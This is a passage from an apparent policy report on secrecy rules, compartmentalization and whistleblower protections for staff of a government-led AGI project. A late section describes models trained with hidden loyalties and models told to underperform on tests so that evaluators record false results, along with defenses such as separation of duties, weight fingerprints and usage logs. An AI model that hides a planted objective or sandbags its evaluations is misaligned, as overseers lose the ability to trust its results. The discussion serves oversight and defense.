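Other duties last only while she has access. Under a 2017 directive from the director of national intelligence, she must report private trips abroad before she leaves, and some agencies also have to approve them. She must report close or continuing relationships with foreigners, and any journalist who asks her for classified information. If she has Top Secret access, she must also report a foreign bank account or a foreign roommate. She must also report certain worrying behavior by colleagues, such as unexplained wealth or an unwillingness to follow security rules. Criticizing the project is not on the list, but a hostile manager could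 try to describe a persistent critic as unwilling to follow security rules.

When she leaves, a security officer debriefs her. She returns every classified document and signs a statement saying so. She also promises to tell the FBI if anyone without authorization tries to get secrets from her. She no longer has to report her holidays, but she is still bound by her promises of secrecy.

### Asking before publishing

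Prepublication review requires staff to submit writing or speech to the government before making it public. Of the secrecy duties, it is the most likely to affect a researcher who wants to criticize the project openly. Its main legal basis is the Supreme Court's decision in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised in 1968 to publish nothing about the agency without its approval. He later published a book about its activities in South Vietnam without submitting the manuscript. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. The Court still ruled that he had to give up all his profits, including about $60,000 in advances, because he had broken his promise.

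The majority reasoned that a former officer may not realize that a harmless-looking detail could expose a source. The CIA's director had testified that foreign sources were quitting because of "Snepp's book and others like it", so his evidence didn't isolate the harm done by this one book. Three justices dissented. Justice Stevens argued that a book without secrets could not have damaged the confidentiality the agreement was supposed to protect, and that no statute authorized the penalty.

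The decision does not give the CIA an absolute veto. If Snepp had submitted the book and refused to make the agency's cuts, the agency would have had to ask a court to block publication. The penalty takes only what an author earns from the breach, so it strongly deters a memoirist with a publisher but takes nothing from a researcher who posts a warning for free.

In *Edgar v. Haines*, five former national security employees sued four agencies, challenging the whole review system as a violation of free speech. Going by Niemeyer's 2021 description of those agencies' rules, the secrecy duties of an AGI project's staff would depend heavily on who ran the project.

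| Agency | What authors must submit | How long review should take |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Anything that mentions the CIA, or intelligence on a subject where the author had classified access | 30 days, or longer for long or complex works |
| Pentagon | Official Pentagon information about military matters, national security or other subjects of significant concern to it | Authors should allow 10 working days for articles and 30 for books |
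| NSA | Anything that might not comply with its secrecy rules | 25 days |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Anything that discusses the office, the intelligence agencies or national security | 30 days |

Reviewers have missed these targets badly. The CIA took 11 months to review Melvin Goodman's *Whistleblower at the CIA*, though it had usually reviewed his earlier books in under two. The Pentagon took about seven months with another plaintiff's manuscript. Richard Immerman waited six months for comments on a history of the CIA, appealed the cuts, and got back roughly 80 percent of the material the agencies had wanted to remove. His case shows that appeals can work and that the first reviewers cut far more than they needed to. If an AI researcher waited 11 months, the project might already have replaced the model she was writing about.

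The appeals court upheld the review system in June 2021. Judge Niemeyer compared review to a funnel, since authors submit a lot of material and the agencies should remove only the small sensitive part. The court reasoned that the plaintiffs had given up much of their right to object by signing the agreements, and that the remaining question was whether the rules were reasonable. It said a few slow reviews didn't prove that the rules were unconstitutional for everyone. It did not decide whether those delays were too long, so an author who faced a long enough delay might still win a narrower case.

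Under the ruling, agencies may also remove facts that newspapers have already printed, because an insider who repeats a rumor can confirm it. If the press reported that a secret project had automated most of its research, an outside commentator could discuss the report freely, but a former member of the project might need permission to repeat it.

The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal on May 23, 2022, according to the Knight Institute's *Edgar v. Haines*. Jameel Jaffer directs the Knight Institute, which helped bring the case. He accepts that the government may protect genuine secrets, but objects that the system covers too much, gives censors too much discretion, and suppresses political speech the public needs. Immerman's experience supports at least the complaint about discretion.

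### The notice on every agreement

A researcher who reads that she may never reveal something "to anyone" might conclude that she can't even tell an inspector general. Congress tried to prevent that misunderstanding with the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012. *Agency Information Collection Activities*, an announcement from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, explains that the act required agencies to update their nondisclosure agreements. The office therefore rewrote section 10 of Standard Form 312.

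The required notice states that the agreement does not override signers' existing rights to communicate with Congress, report violations of law and certain other wrongdoing to an inspector general, or use other whistleblower protections. If the agreement conflicts with those rights, the rights take precedence.

But the notice preserves her existing obligations about classified information too. It protects a classified disclosure only if another law already allows that disclosure. She can't rely on it to send evidence to a newspaper or an outside AI expert, or to give compartmented details to whichever member of Congress she trusts most. It may not help her at all with a policy objection, such as that the project is lawful but reckless.

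### Losing a clearance, money or liberty

The easiest penalty for officials to impose is revoking a staff member's clearance. She can lose it even if she has leaked nothing, and she can't do her job without it.

Under *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts will rarely second-guess a clearance decision. The Navy denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine repair base, because of past criminal convictions and a drinking problem, and then dismissed him because his job required one. He appealed to the board that hears federal employees' cases. The Supreme Court held, 5–3, that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the proper procedures but not whether it was right to deny the clearance. The majority thought that predicting who might betray a secret was a matter for the agency.

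Lower courts have applied that principle to people who say officials had a hidden bad motive for a security decision. Justia's *U.S. 4th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries* describes a case in which Nathan Mowery accused the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency of religious discrimination and retaliation. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit because judging the claim would have required reviewing the merits of the agency's security decision. A researcher who lost her clearance after making a complaint could face the same obstacle. *Egan* left Congress free to allow more review, and Congress has since created a separate appeal for whistleblowers, but that appeal goes to executive branch officials.

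Staff who broke their secrecy duties could face the same financial penalties as Snepp, along with any claims the government can make under Standard Form 312. The main criminal law is the Espionage Act of 1917. Willfully giving national defense information to someone not entitled to it is punishable under the Act by up to ten years in prison, even if the person hoped to help the public. A separate statute sets the same maximum for disclosing classified information about codes or intercepted communications, which could cover much of an AI project at the NSA. Knowingly taking classified documents home can lead to up to five years in prison.

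### Which AI research could become secret

The government can classify the researcher's work for the project because it controls that work. The White House order on classification forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. That limit would probably give little protection to someone working on an AGI project, since the government would have set up the project for national security reasons.

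The government would find it harder to restrict her earlier work at the lab. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets it order secrecy for a private invention, even one it did not fund, but only after somebody applies for a patent. If a defense agency concludes that publishing the invention would harm national security, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order normally lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. The inventor can ask for compensation. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the patent and face up to two years in prison.

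About 6,000 of these orders were in effect in 2022. In 1978 the NSA obtained orders covering a professor's encryption device and a privately developed voice scrambler, then dropped both after public protests. The act would seldom cover the algorithmic discoveries that most worry Aschenbrenner and Gladstone, because a lab can keep a training method secret without filing for a patent.

Nuclear law goes much further. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, whoever that person works for, unless the government declassifies it. No official has to classify it first. Under a similar law for AI, the researcher would take on secrecy duties even if she turned down the Pentagon job and never joined a project or signed a form.

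Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the nuclear law as a reasonable model for classifying dangerous AI research, but they expect a serious constitutional problem. Stopping researchers from publishing would be what lawyers call a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher note that this may mean persuading a judge that misaligned AI poses such a threat.

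They think the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably protects commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. They also think it probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If they are right, Congress could restrict the release of weights more easily than it could stop a researcher from explaining how she trained them.

The nuclear rule has never been fully tested in court. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had pieced it together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

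Congress could pass a similar law for AI, and a narrow one might survive a court challenge, for example a ban on publishing detailed instructions for a specific weapon. A law covering AI research in general would be much harder to defend, because scientists all over the world already publish on the subject and few of their papers pose the immediate danger that courts require.

### Staff without American citizenship

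Some of the researcher's colleagues could not join her on the project. Normally only American citizens can get a clearance, so years of legal residence are not enough. Agencies make rare exceptions for foreigners with special skills, but only for a specific purpose and usually only up to the Secret level. They also can't give a foreigner access to anything the United States wouldn't share with that person's country, which would rule out almost everything important for a Chinese citizen working on AGI.

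*America's Superintelligence Project* reports that a "large fraction" of researchers at the leading American labs are Chinese nationals. Naturalized citizens can get clearances, but vetting may take longer if they have close relatives abroad.

Colleagues who stayed outside the project would have none of its secrecy duties. They could criticize it in public, although someone whose visa depends on a company with a large Pentagon contract might hesitate. They would also know very little about it. A researcher on the project who found a strange result couldn't show it to a former teammate from Canada or China, even if that person was the best one to explain it.

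### What she could still say in public

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

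For most signatories, this was a fairly safe kind of dissent. The blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatures, nearly a quarter, were anonymous in a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

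| What she wants to do | At the private lab | In the classified project |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the letter | Yes, unless company policy forbids it | Probably, but she might need review first |
| Brief an outside evaluator | With the company's permission | Only if the government clears and admits the evaluator |
| Tweet a doubt | Yes, at some risk to her job | Only if it reveals nothing from her work, and perhaps only after review |

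The letter's text contains nothing from a classified project, so adding her name would probably not break Standard Form 312. But the letter claims that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and if she signed as a member of a secret project that had just done this, readers could treat her name as confirmation. She could sign as an employee of her company and leave the project out, but a cautious person would still ask for review. Signing anonymously would not remove her secrecy duties.

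Helping to write such a letter would be harder. The Justice Department's rule for its own staff with compartmented access, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), requires them to submit covered material for review before showing it to a co-author or anyone else without authorization. The rule also applies when they help a friend write such material. Under a rule like that, a staff member could not circulate drafts about her work among colleagues from other labs and wait until the end to get approval.

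Outside evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities or check a developer's claims about safety. A lab employee who briefed one without permission might lose her job, and the company might sue her. Prosecutors could charge her with stealing trade secrets only in narrower circumstances, such as when she meant someone else to profit from them. In the government-led project, her company would have no power to approve the meeting, and even a spoken summary of a classified test could be a crime unless the evaluator was authorized to hear it. Officials could admit evaluators, who would then have to sign the same agreements as staff and could not publish what they found.

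Even a brief tweet expressing doubt can reveal something, as some of the comments people made when they signed the letter show. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote, as thezvi quotes him, that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and "right now I kind of wish it was harder". This is a wry remark from someone at a private lab, but if a member of a secret project made it, a rival would learn that the research was going very well, which her agency might consider classified.

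A company employee on the project who wanted to publish a sentence about it could submit the sentence for review and wait. A general post saying that governments should be careful with AGI would be easier to defend, because people who work for the government keep some First Amendment protection when they speak as citizens about public matters. The company, as a private employer, could still object. The safest post would be a doubt that anyone outside the project could have written, but the public would learn nothing new from it about what the project was doing.

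## How compartmentalization keeps insiders from recognizing misuse

Secrecy duties limit what a researcher can tell other people, and compartmentalization also limits what she finds out. If she never recognizes a misuse, she can't report it, however good the reporting channels are.

One document will rarely reveal the misuse of an AI model. To recognize it, a person usually has to know what the developers trained the model to do, who is giving it instructions, what it is working on, and what legal authority covers the work. Suppose a political adviser is using a government-led AGI project's model to read the private messages of Americans who organize protests. The project's compartments might distribute the facts like this:

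| Fact | Who knows it | How it looks to them |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned to find a group's organizers from its messages | The training team | A tool for finding terrorist cells |
| The requests come from a political adviser | The staff who manage user accounts | A code-named account with a valid clearance |
| The messages belong to Americans | The data team | Material that some agency must have collected lawfully |
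| The legal opinion covers only foreign terrorist groups | One or two lawyers | A sound opinion about foreign intelligence |

Each person in the table has a reasonable explanation for what they see, so misuse can go unrecognized without anyone lying or even being careless. If the training engineer asks whose messages the model will read, her manager can correctly answer that she doesn't need to know that to do her job.

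### A rough calculation

Compartmentalization can quickly shrink the group of people who could notice misuse. As a hypothetical example, suppose the project has 2,000 staff, recognizing a misuse requires knowing four facts, and each person has an independent 10 percent chance of access to each fact. On average, about 200 people would know any given fact, 20 would know two given facts, 2 would know three (2,000 × 0.1³), and 0.2 would know all four (2,000 × 0.1⁴). The chance that anyone knows all four is only about 18 percent.

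The staff would know far more collectively. With the same numbers, about 2,600 pairs of colleagues would hold all four facts between them, and any of these pairs might work out the truth by talking. But sharing these facts across compartments is an unauthorized disclosure, and neither person could tell beforehand that the other had the missing facts.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because leaders tend to have access to everything. Suppose 20 leaders know all four facts, and the other 1,980 people have just enough access to keep the overall average at 10 percent. The expected number of people who know all four facts rises from 0.2 to about 20, but outside the leadership it falls to about 0.14. If a leader ordered the misuse, the people best placed to recognize it would be that leader's closest colleagues, some of whom may be taking part.

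Recognizing misuse in a real project would be easier than this in some ways and harder in others. Computer administrators and security officers often see across compartments, and some misuse is blatant enough to recognize from a single fact, such as a request to find embarrassing material about a senator. But people with access to a fact may never read it or think about it.

### What the bomb's builders knew

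General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the Army, made compartmentalization its basic rule. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he called it "the very heart of security" and wrote that each person should know everything needed for the job "and nothing else".

About 125,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, and most of them didn't know they were helping to build a bomb. At the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women, many of them just out of high school, sat at control panels and turned knobs to keep needles within a set range. They were running machines that separated the uranium needed for a bomb from ordinary uranium. Most learned this only in August 1945, when news of Hiroshima broke. They did the job very well, so their ignorance didn't reduce production.

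Compartmentalization could have made the Manhattan Project much less safe. In his 1975 talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that his colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers moving containers of uranium dissolved in water. Segrè asked whether they planned to handle the purified uranium in the same way, and they said they did. Water slows neutrons, so it takes much less purified uranium to start a chain reaction in water than when dry. The Army had not told the plant's staff this because it was part of the physics of the bomb. Segrè knew the physics and had seen the containers, so he recognized the danger at once. The officers in charge let Feynman explain the physics to the staff after he told the officers that Los Alamos could not otherwise take responsibility for the plant's safety.

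Feynman told another story about technicians at Los Alamos who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They had finished three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them the purpose, they finished nine problems in three months and invented better methods on their own. Feynman may have embellished the story, and practice probably explains some of the improvement. Still, people plausibly notice more when they know what their work is for.

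Los Alamos had looser rules than the other sites because its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves to let the scientists discuss their work across groups. That openness helped them solve problems, but it also helped the spy Klaus Fuchs, so Groves was right that it carried a risk. It also made objection possible. The scientists who petitioned the president in July 1945 about the use of the bomb could do so because they knew what they had been working on. The workers who turned knobs at Oak Ridge couldn't have joined them, because they didn't know what their work was for.

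The Manhattan Project shows that tens of thousands of competent people can spend years building something without knowing what it is, though the project was lawful and so isn't an example of hidden misuse.

### The surveillance program of 2001

A closer precedent for misuse is the surveillance program that President George W. Bush secretly authorized on October 4, 2001. It allowed the NSA to intercept some communications into and out of the United States without the court order that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally required. Bush renewed the authorization about every 45 days. After the program ended, Congress told the inspectors general of five agencies to review it, and they published their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009).

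Each renewal of the surveillance program needed evidence of a continuing terrorist threat, which CIA analysts supplied. At first nobody told these analysts about the program, so they didn't know how officials would use their work. The CIA director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph, originally provided by a senior White House official, to the resulting memo, which recommended that the president authorize the surveillance. CIA lawyers then checked whether the memo made a compelling case, and asked the analysts for more about the threat if it didn't. The inspectors general didn't conclude that anyone had exaggerated the threat, but the analysts would have had trouble noticing if someone had.

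The legal review was even narrower. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows, usually has several lawyers check each opinion. The White House gave only one of them, John Yoo, access to the program, and he remained the only one until he left in May 2003. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, learned from the press that Yoo had worked on it. Outside the FBI, only two other people at the department knew about the program in that period, including Attorney General John Ashcroft, who approved it as legal the day he learned of it.

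The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, took Ashcroft's signature as assurance that the program was lawful. Ashcroft relied on Yoo's legal work, and Yoo's memos described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately. The NSA employees who could have corrected those descriptions weren't allowed to read the memos. A leaked working draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009) reports that the agency's top lawyer asked to see the original opinion. The vice president's counsel refused, but read him a few paragraphs over a secure telephone line. The NSA's lawyers independently concluded that the program was legal, though they never formally documented their reasoning.

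Many people had clearances for the program. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General, the total reached 3,033 by January 2007:

| Organization | People cleared |
|---|---|
| NSA | 1,936 |
| FBI | 467 |
| CIA | 460 |
| Justice Department (excluding the FBI) | 64 |
| Congress | 60 |
| All others | 46 |

This total greatly overstates how many people could judge whether the program was legal. For the first few years, one level of clearance revealed only that the program existed. Most of the NSA's operations staff could not read the president's authorization, and neither could the manager who approved the targets. They had to ask the agency's lawyers what it allowed. An internal investigation found that this restriction was a primary cause of two early violations, in which the staff exceeded the authorization.

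The NSA's inspector general wasn't admitted to the program until August 2002, ten months after it began, because Hayden needed the White House's approval to admit him. According to a timeline released by the NSA Office of the Inspector General, he asked for the legal opinions on December 8, 2003, and the vice president's counsel told him that the request had to come from Hayden. The inspector general wrote to Hayden the next day, but Hayden later said that he himself had never asked for the opinion. The inspector general told investigators that his lack of access hadn't stopped him from overseeing the program, although he found it "strange" that the NSA had to run it without knowing the legal theory behind it.

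The flaws emerged after the White House let two more Justice Department lawyers into the program in 2003. Patrick Philbin replaced Yoo as Ashcroft's adviser on it, and then persuaded the vice president's counsel to admit Jack Goldsmith, who had taken over Bybee's job. They noticed that Yoo had not mentioned a section of the 1978 law that allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. That section suggests Congress meant the law to apply in wartime, which Yoo had denied. They also found that his memos did not accurately describe everything the NSA was doing. Ashcroft wrote in May 2004 that he had been certifying the program under a "misimpression" until they explained this to him. By then, the president had changed or stopped the activities the department considered unlawful, after several senior officials prepared to resign.

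The Justice Department's inspector general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to have relied on a single lawyer for the legal opinions. The department also lacked its best advice on whether it had to give defendants any of the evidence, because no one who prosecuted terrorism cases knew about the program until mid-2004.

This case is strong evidence that compartments can hide a legal problem from the people responsible for finding it, but weaker evidence about deliberate abuse, because the NSA's inspector general found no intentional misuse of the program. The inspectors general could not interview Yoo or Ashcroft, so they never learned how hard Ashcroft had pressed to have more of his staff admitted.

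### What AI changes

The NSA's surveillance program needed a lot of people. On the first weekend, managers called staff at home and asked them to come in for secret briefings. Soon 20 analysts, reporters and software developers were working around the clock in three shifts. An AI model could do much of that work. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo expects that only a few teams, the leaders and the security staff would know what the newest systems could do. He thinks an AGI project could use fewer people than Google used for Dragonfly, its censored search engine for China, or Maven, its work on drone video for the Pentagon.

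In the earlier calculation, cutting the staff from 2,000 to 200 reduces the expected number of people who know all four facts from 0.2 to 0.02. But members of a small team may each know more. If 50 people each had a 50 percent chance of knowing any one fact, about three would know all four. However, a leader who needs only 50 people can choose them for their loyalty.

The AI systems that replace the rest of the staff might be even easier to keep uninformed. Forethought's researchers point out that AI systems will by default have much less context than people and be easier to fool. For example, each copy of a model might receive one batch of messages and a false statement that a court had approved the search. A human analyst could later hear on the news that a protest organizer had been arrested and remember the name from the messages.

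A model's purpose can also be hidden in its training. The NSA's staff could in principle have discovered what they were part of by reading the president's order, but nobody can read a model's weights to find out whom it serves. Even someone with access to every compartment could therefore miss a secret loyalty known only to the person who planted it. A leader could also tell a secretly loyal model to hide its abilities by performing badly on tests, so testers might record false results.

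Forethought's researchers do not think this would be easy today. Deceptive training still takes a lot of technical work, and the deception it produces is basic and easy to discover. They expect this to change if AI systems do the development work.

In one experiment, teams of auditors looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The teams with access to the training data found it, while the team that could only send the model questions did not. Their success is encouraging, but this was an exercise, and a more capable model might hide an objective better. The experiment also suggests that compartmentalization would do particular harm by keeping training data from the people who test the finished model.

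### Divided authority and divided knowledge

Dividing work can also prevent misuse. An engineer who controlled every stage of training could plant a secret loyalty alone. Forethought's researchers therefore recommend a "separation of duties", in which no team controls the whole process. One team might write the specification, a document describing how the model should behave. Another would write general software that turns specifications into training examples, a third would use it to produce the examples for this model, and a fourth would run the training. More than one person would review all the code.

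The researchers also propose that developers compute a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and store it in several places. If someone altered the model later, the fingerprint would no longer match. Two people could still conspire to write and approve harmful code, but these measures make a secret loyalty much harder to plant.

This advice is compatible with the case against compartments because a project can divide authority without dividing knowledge. It can require several people to act before something can happen, while letting each of them see what the others are doing. Software companies routinely do this by letting an engineer read all of a program's code but change only part of it. An AGI project could do the same with its training process.

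Suppose the team producing the training examples is told to reward the model for deferring to one particular official. If its members can read the specification, they can see that it doesn't mention that official and ask why. If the specification is in another compartment, they will probably assume that it requires this deference. The team has the same limited power to change the model in both cases, but it can tell that something is wrong only if it can read the specification.

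The 2001 surveillance program formally divided authority among four officials. The CIA director signed the threat memo, the defense secretary co-signed it, the attorney general approved the program's legality, and the president signed the authorization. But the attorney general's approval was a weak safeguard because his only adviser had described the activities inaccurately and he couldn't check the facts himself.

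If all staff could read everything, a spy on any one team could learn the whole training process, including the algorithmic secrets that Aschenbrenner most wants to protect. A project could limit this risk by keeping compartments for most staff and giving a few reviewers access to every compartment.

### Logs and reviewers

Those reviewers would need good records, such as a usage log that shows who sent each request, which version of the model answered, what data it used and when. If users also had to state the legal authority for each task, a single log entry would contain most of the facts that compartmentalization separates.

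Forethought's researchers want reviewers to see each user's role and duties alongside the log, because some misuse shows up only across many sessions. One search for a protest organizer might be ordinary police work, but five thousand such searches by a political adviser in the month before an election would be hard to justify.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes comprehensive logging of the government's AI use. The logs would count as federal records, and software would automatically report suspicious behavior to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that approves intelligence wiretaps. AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they create records as they work. But government contracts often forbid AI companies from retaining any data, so the companies can't be relied on to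 keep these logs.

The surveillance program offers some evidence that this kind of checking works. In 2005 the NSA's inspector general compared the phone numbers and internet addresses managers had approved for interception with those the agency was actually intercepting. He found several kinds of error, including targets the agency should already have dropped. In another incident, investigators could not determine exactly what the agency had collected because the collection records had been purged in 2004.

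In the calculation with 20 leaders, an average of about 0.14 people outside the leadership would know all four facts. Adding two reviewers with access to every compartment would raise that to more than 2, while increasing the number of people who could leak everything from about 20 to 22. This would help only if the leaders could not choose or dismiss the reviewers.

Leaders might also try to keep their own use of the models out of the logs. Forethought's researchers warn that executives could demand unmonitored access to the best models, arguing that monitoring slows them down or creates legal risk. Reviewers could look for missing entries by comparing the log with the data center's records of computing power used. A large unexplained difference would be suspicious even if reviewers couldn't tell what the model had been doing.

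Logs are much less useful against a secret loyalty, because the requests might look normal while the model favored one person. Reviewers would need the training data and code as well. A review after the fact also can't prevent harm that takes only one request, such as an attack on a power grid.

The main benefit for an engineer inside a compartment is that she would no longer have to work out for herself how the model was being used. If she noticed that it was learning to identify protest organizers, she could take that one fact to a reviewer with the right access. The reviewer could look up who was using the model, on whose messages and under what authority, without telling her any of it.

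## Lawful reporting channels under present US law

An engineer who recognizes misuse on a government-led AGI project has to find someone legally allowed to hear about it. No single US statute covers everyone who might work on such a project. Her rights depend on who employs her, which agency runs the project, and whether the work counts as intelligence.

| Employee | Main statute | What she may report | To whom | Protection | Remedy |
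|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servant outside the intelligence agencies | Whistleblower Protection Act | Illegality, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, danger to the public | Almost anyone if unclassified; a short list if classified | No reprisal at work | Special Counsel, an appeals board, then a court |
| Defense contractor's employee | 10 U.S.C. 4701 | The same, mostly if connected with the contract | Congress, inspectors general, law enforcement and a few others | No reprisal by the company | Inspector general, agency head, then a jury trial |
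| Energy Department contractor's employee | 50 U.S.C. 2702 for defense work; 41 U.S.C. 4712 generally | Under 2702, illegality, abuse and false statements to Congress | Under 2702, oversight committees, the inspector general or the FBI | No reprisal by the company | Under 2702, a department hearing office, then the secretary |
| Intelligence agency employee or contractor | 50 U.S.C. 3234; the 1998 whistleblower law | Illegality, mismanagement, abuse, danger; "urgent concerns" | Supervisors, inspectors general, the intelligence committees | No reprisal at work | Executive branch only |
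| Private lab employee under a DPA order | A contractor law if there is a contract; otherwise mainly state law | Contract wrongdoing; under state law, mainly illegality | The contractor list; under state law, mainly government agencies and managers | No reprisal by the company | As for contractors, or a claim under state law |

These laws mainly forbid reprisals such as dismissal or demotion. An employee needs separate permission to hand over classified evidence. Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code, which covers civilian agencies' contractors, explicitly provides no right to disclose classified information unless another law does. An employee therefore needs both a law that protects her job and a recipient authorized to see the evidence.

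### Civil servants

Civil servants outside the intelligence agencies have the widest choice of reporting channels. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, an official at the Commerce Department who finds unclassified evidence of a crime can usually give it to anyone, including a reporter. She can take classified evidence to an inspector general, to someone her agency head has designated, or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against civil servants. A 2019 amendment also protects her if she takes classified evidence to Congress, as long as it was classified by an agency outside the intelligence community and reveals no intelligence sources or methods. An official on an AGI project run by the Commerce Department would therefore have a good claim to protection if she showed a congressional committee a classified test report.

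If her agency punishes her, she can complain to the Special Counsel, then to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order the agency to reinstate her, and finally to a federal appeals court. *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, a guide for federal staff, explains that a complaint about a reprisal against her clearance goes first to her own agency's inspector general instead.

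The act excludes the CIA, the NSA and several other agencies, and the president can also exclude any unit whose principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A U.S. Senate report on amending the act discussed agencies that lost their protections retroactively. Since 2012, the president has had to exclude a unit before a reprisal occurs, so an employee can't lose her protection afterwards. A president could still place an AGI project in an excluded unit from the beginning.

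### Contractors and the intelligence exclusion

If the government works through companies, most of the researchers will depend on two nearly identical laws for whistleblower protection. Section 4701 covers contractors for the Pentagon and NASA, and section 4712 covers those for most other agencies. A contractor's employee need only reasonably believe that her information is evidence of wrongdoing, so she is still protected if she is honestly mistaken. She can report it to a member of Congress, a representative of a congressional committee, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditors), the officials who manage the contract, law enforcement, a court, or the people at her company who handle misconduct. The list does not include newspapers or the outside organizations that test AI models.

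If her company dismisses her for such a report, she has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The agency head then has 30 days to order the company to reinstate her and pay what she lost, or to refuse. If the agency head refuses, or has issued no order 210 days after her complaint, she can sue the company and ask for a jury. No agreement with her employer can waive these rights. This is a much stronger remedy than intelligence staff have, although an AI project could train and deploy a new model in the seven months she might wait.

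The company can't excuse a reprisal by showing that a government official requested it, unless the request was a "nondiscretionary directive" that the official had the authority to give. This exception could matter on a classified project, where the company might argue that it had no choice if an official with authority over access ordered it to take the employee off the program.

Neither law applies to the intelligence community. They also don't protect an intelligence contractor's employee if her report relates to an intelligence agency's activity, or if she discovered the problem while working for such an agency. Suppose an AI company has one contract with an Army research office and another with the NSA. An engineer on the Army contract can rely on section 4701 if she reports that Army officials are misusing the model. If she learns from a colleague that the NSA is misusing the same model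 and reports that, section 4701 doesn't protect her, even though she works on the Army contract.

For a private lab employee under a DPA order, coverage under section 4701 depends on whether the order comes with a contract, which the section defines as one "awarded by the head of an agency". An instruction to limit private training runs would not meet that definition, so she might have only state law and her company's procedures to rely on. A 2016 federal law would at least protect her from liability for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if she did so solely to report a suspected violation of law.

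### The Energy Department exception

Employees and contractors engaged in the Energy Department's "defense activities" have a more direct route for reporting classified evidence under the U.S. Code's *Whistleblower protection program*. They can take it to a member of the congressional committee that oversees the agency concerned, a committee staff member with the right clearance, the FBI, or the department's inspector general.

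An employee must get guidance from the inspector general's office before she makes the disclosure, and must follow the security steps it recommends. The office tells her who may receive the evidence and tries to protect her identity. She doesn't need the energy secretary's permission, so a secretary who had ordered the misuse would have no formal opportunity to stop her.

She needs "direct and specific evidence", which is hard to get if she has seen only one compartment's share of the facts. This law doesn't cover reports of a danger to public safety, though section 4712 might protect an unclassified warning about one. If the department punishes her, its hearings office investigates and the secretary decides on a remedy, but the law doesn't give her the right to sue.

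Whether an AGI project would count as a defense activity depends on its design. A laboratory that trained a model to help maintain nuclear weapons would probably qualify. The Genesis Mission, whose stated purpose is scientific discovery, would be a harder case. Two researchers might work at the same laboratory and only one be able to use this route.

### Intelligence staff

The U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* gives intelligence staff their main protection against reprisals. It covers six agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, and any others the president has designated. An employee or contractor can make a lawful report to a supervisor, the agency head, the director of national intelligence, an inspector general, or an intelligence committee or one of its members. The report can be about ordinary mismanagement, whereas the contractor laws require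 "gross" mismanagement. A report to a supervisor who took part in the abuse can still count, though making one would be risky.

Congress left enforcement to the president and gave whistleblowers no right to sue. If the president had ordered the misuse, a whistleblower would be relying on the president's subordinates to protect her. The law also doesn't apply if the agency dismisses her under one of several special security powers, finds that the dismissal is in the interest of the United States, and tells the intelligence committees within 30 days. An agency head could use that exception to punish a whistleblower, although the notice would give the committees a reason to ask questions.

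A contractor's employee at an Army intelligence unit could also fall outside both laws unless the president has designated the unit. The contractor laws exclude the entire intelligence community, including the intelligence branches of the armed forces and of several civilian departments, while the intelligence law covers only the six named agencies and those that the president has added.

Officials might also take away her clearance, and under *Egan* the courts largely can't review that decision. Section 3341(j) of the U.S. Code forbids officials at any agency to do this as a reprisal, and it also covers contractors' staff. She has 90 days to appeal within the agency and, if she loses, 60 more to appeal to the director of national intelligence. If she wins, the agency must restore her position as nearly as is reasonable, and can pay her up to $300,000 in damages. But reviewers must give "utmost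 deference" to the agency's assessment of the security threat, and no court can review the result. She also can't appeal if the agency suspends her clearance for up to a year while it investigates her.

Section 3341(j) lists fewer recipients than the personnel law. It protects reports to supervisors and inspectors general, and disclosures that follow the 1998 procedure, but it doesn't list reports directly to an intelligence committee. Under another clause, the section doesn't authorize action against someone who "lawfully discloses information to Congress". That helps only if the disclosure was lawful, which is disputed when the information is classified.

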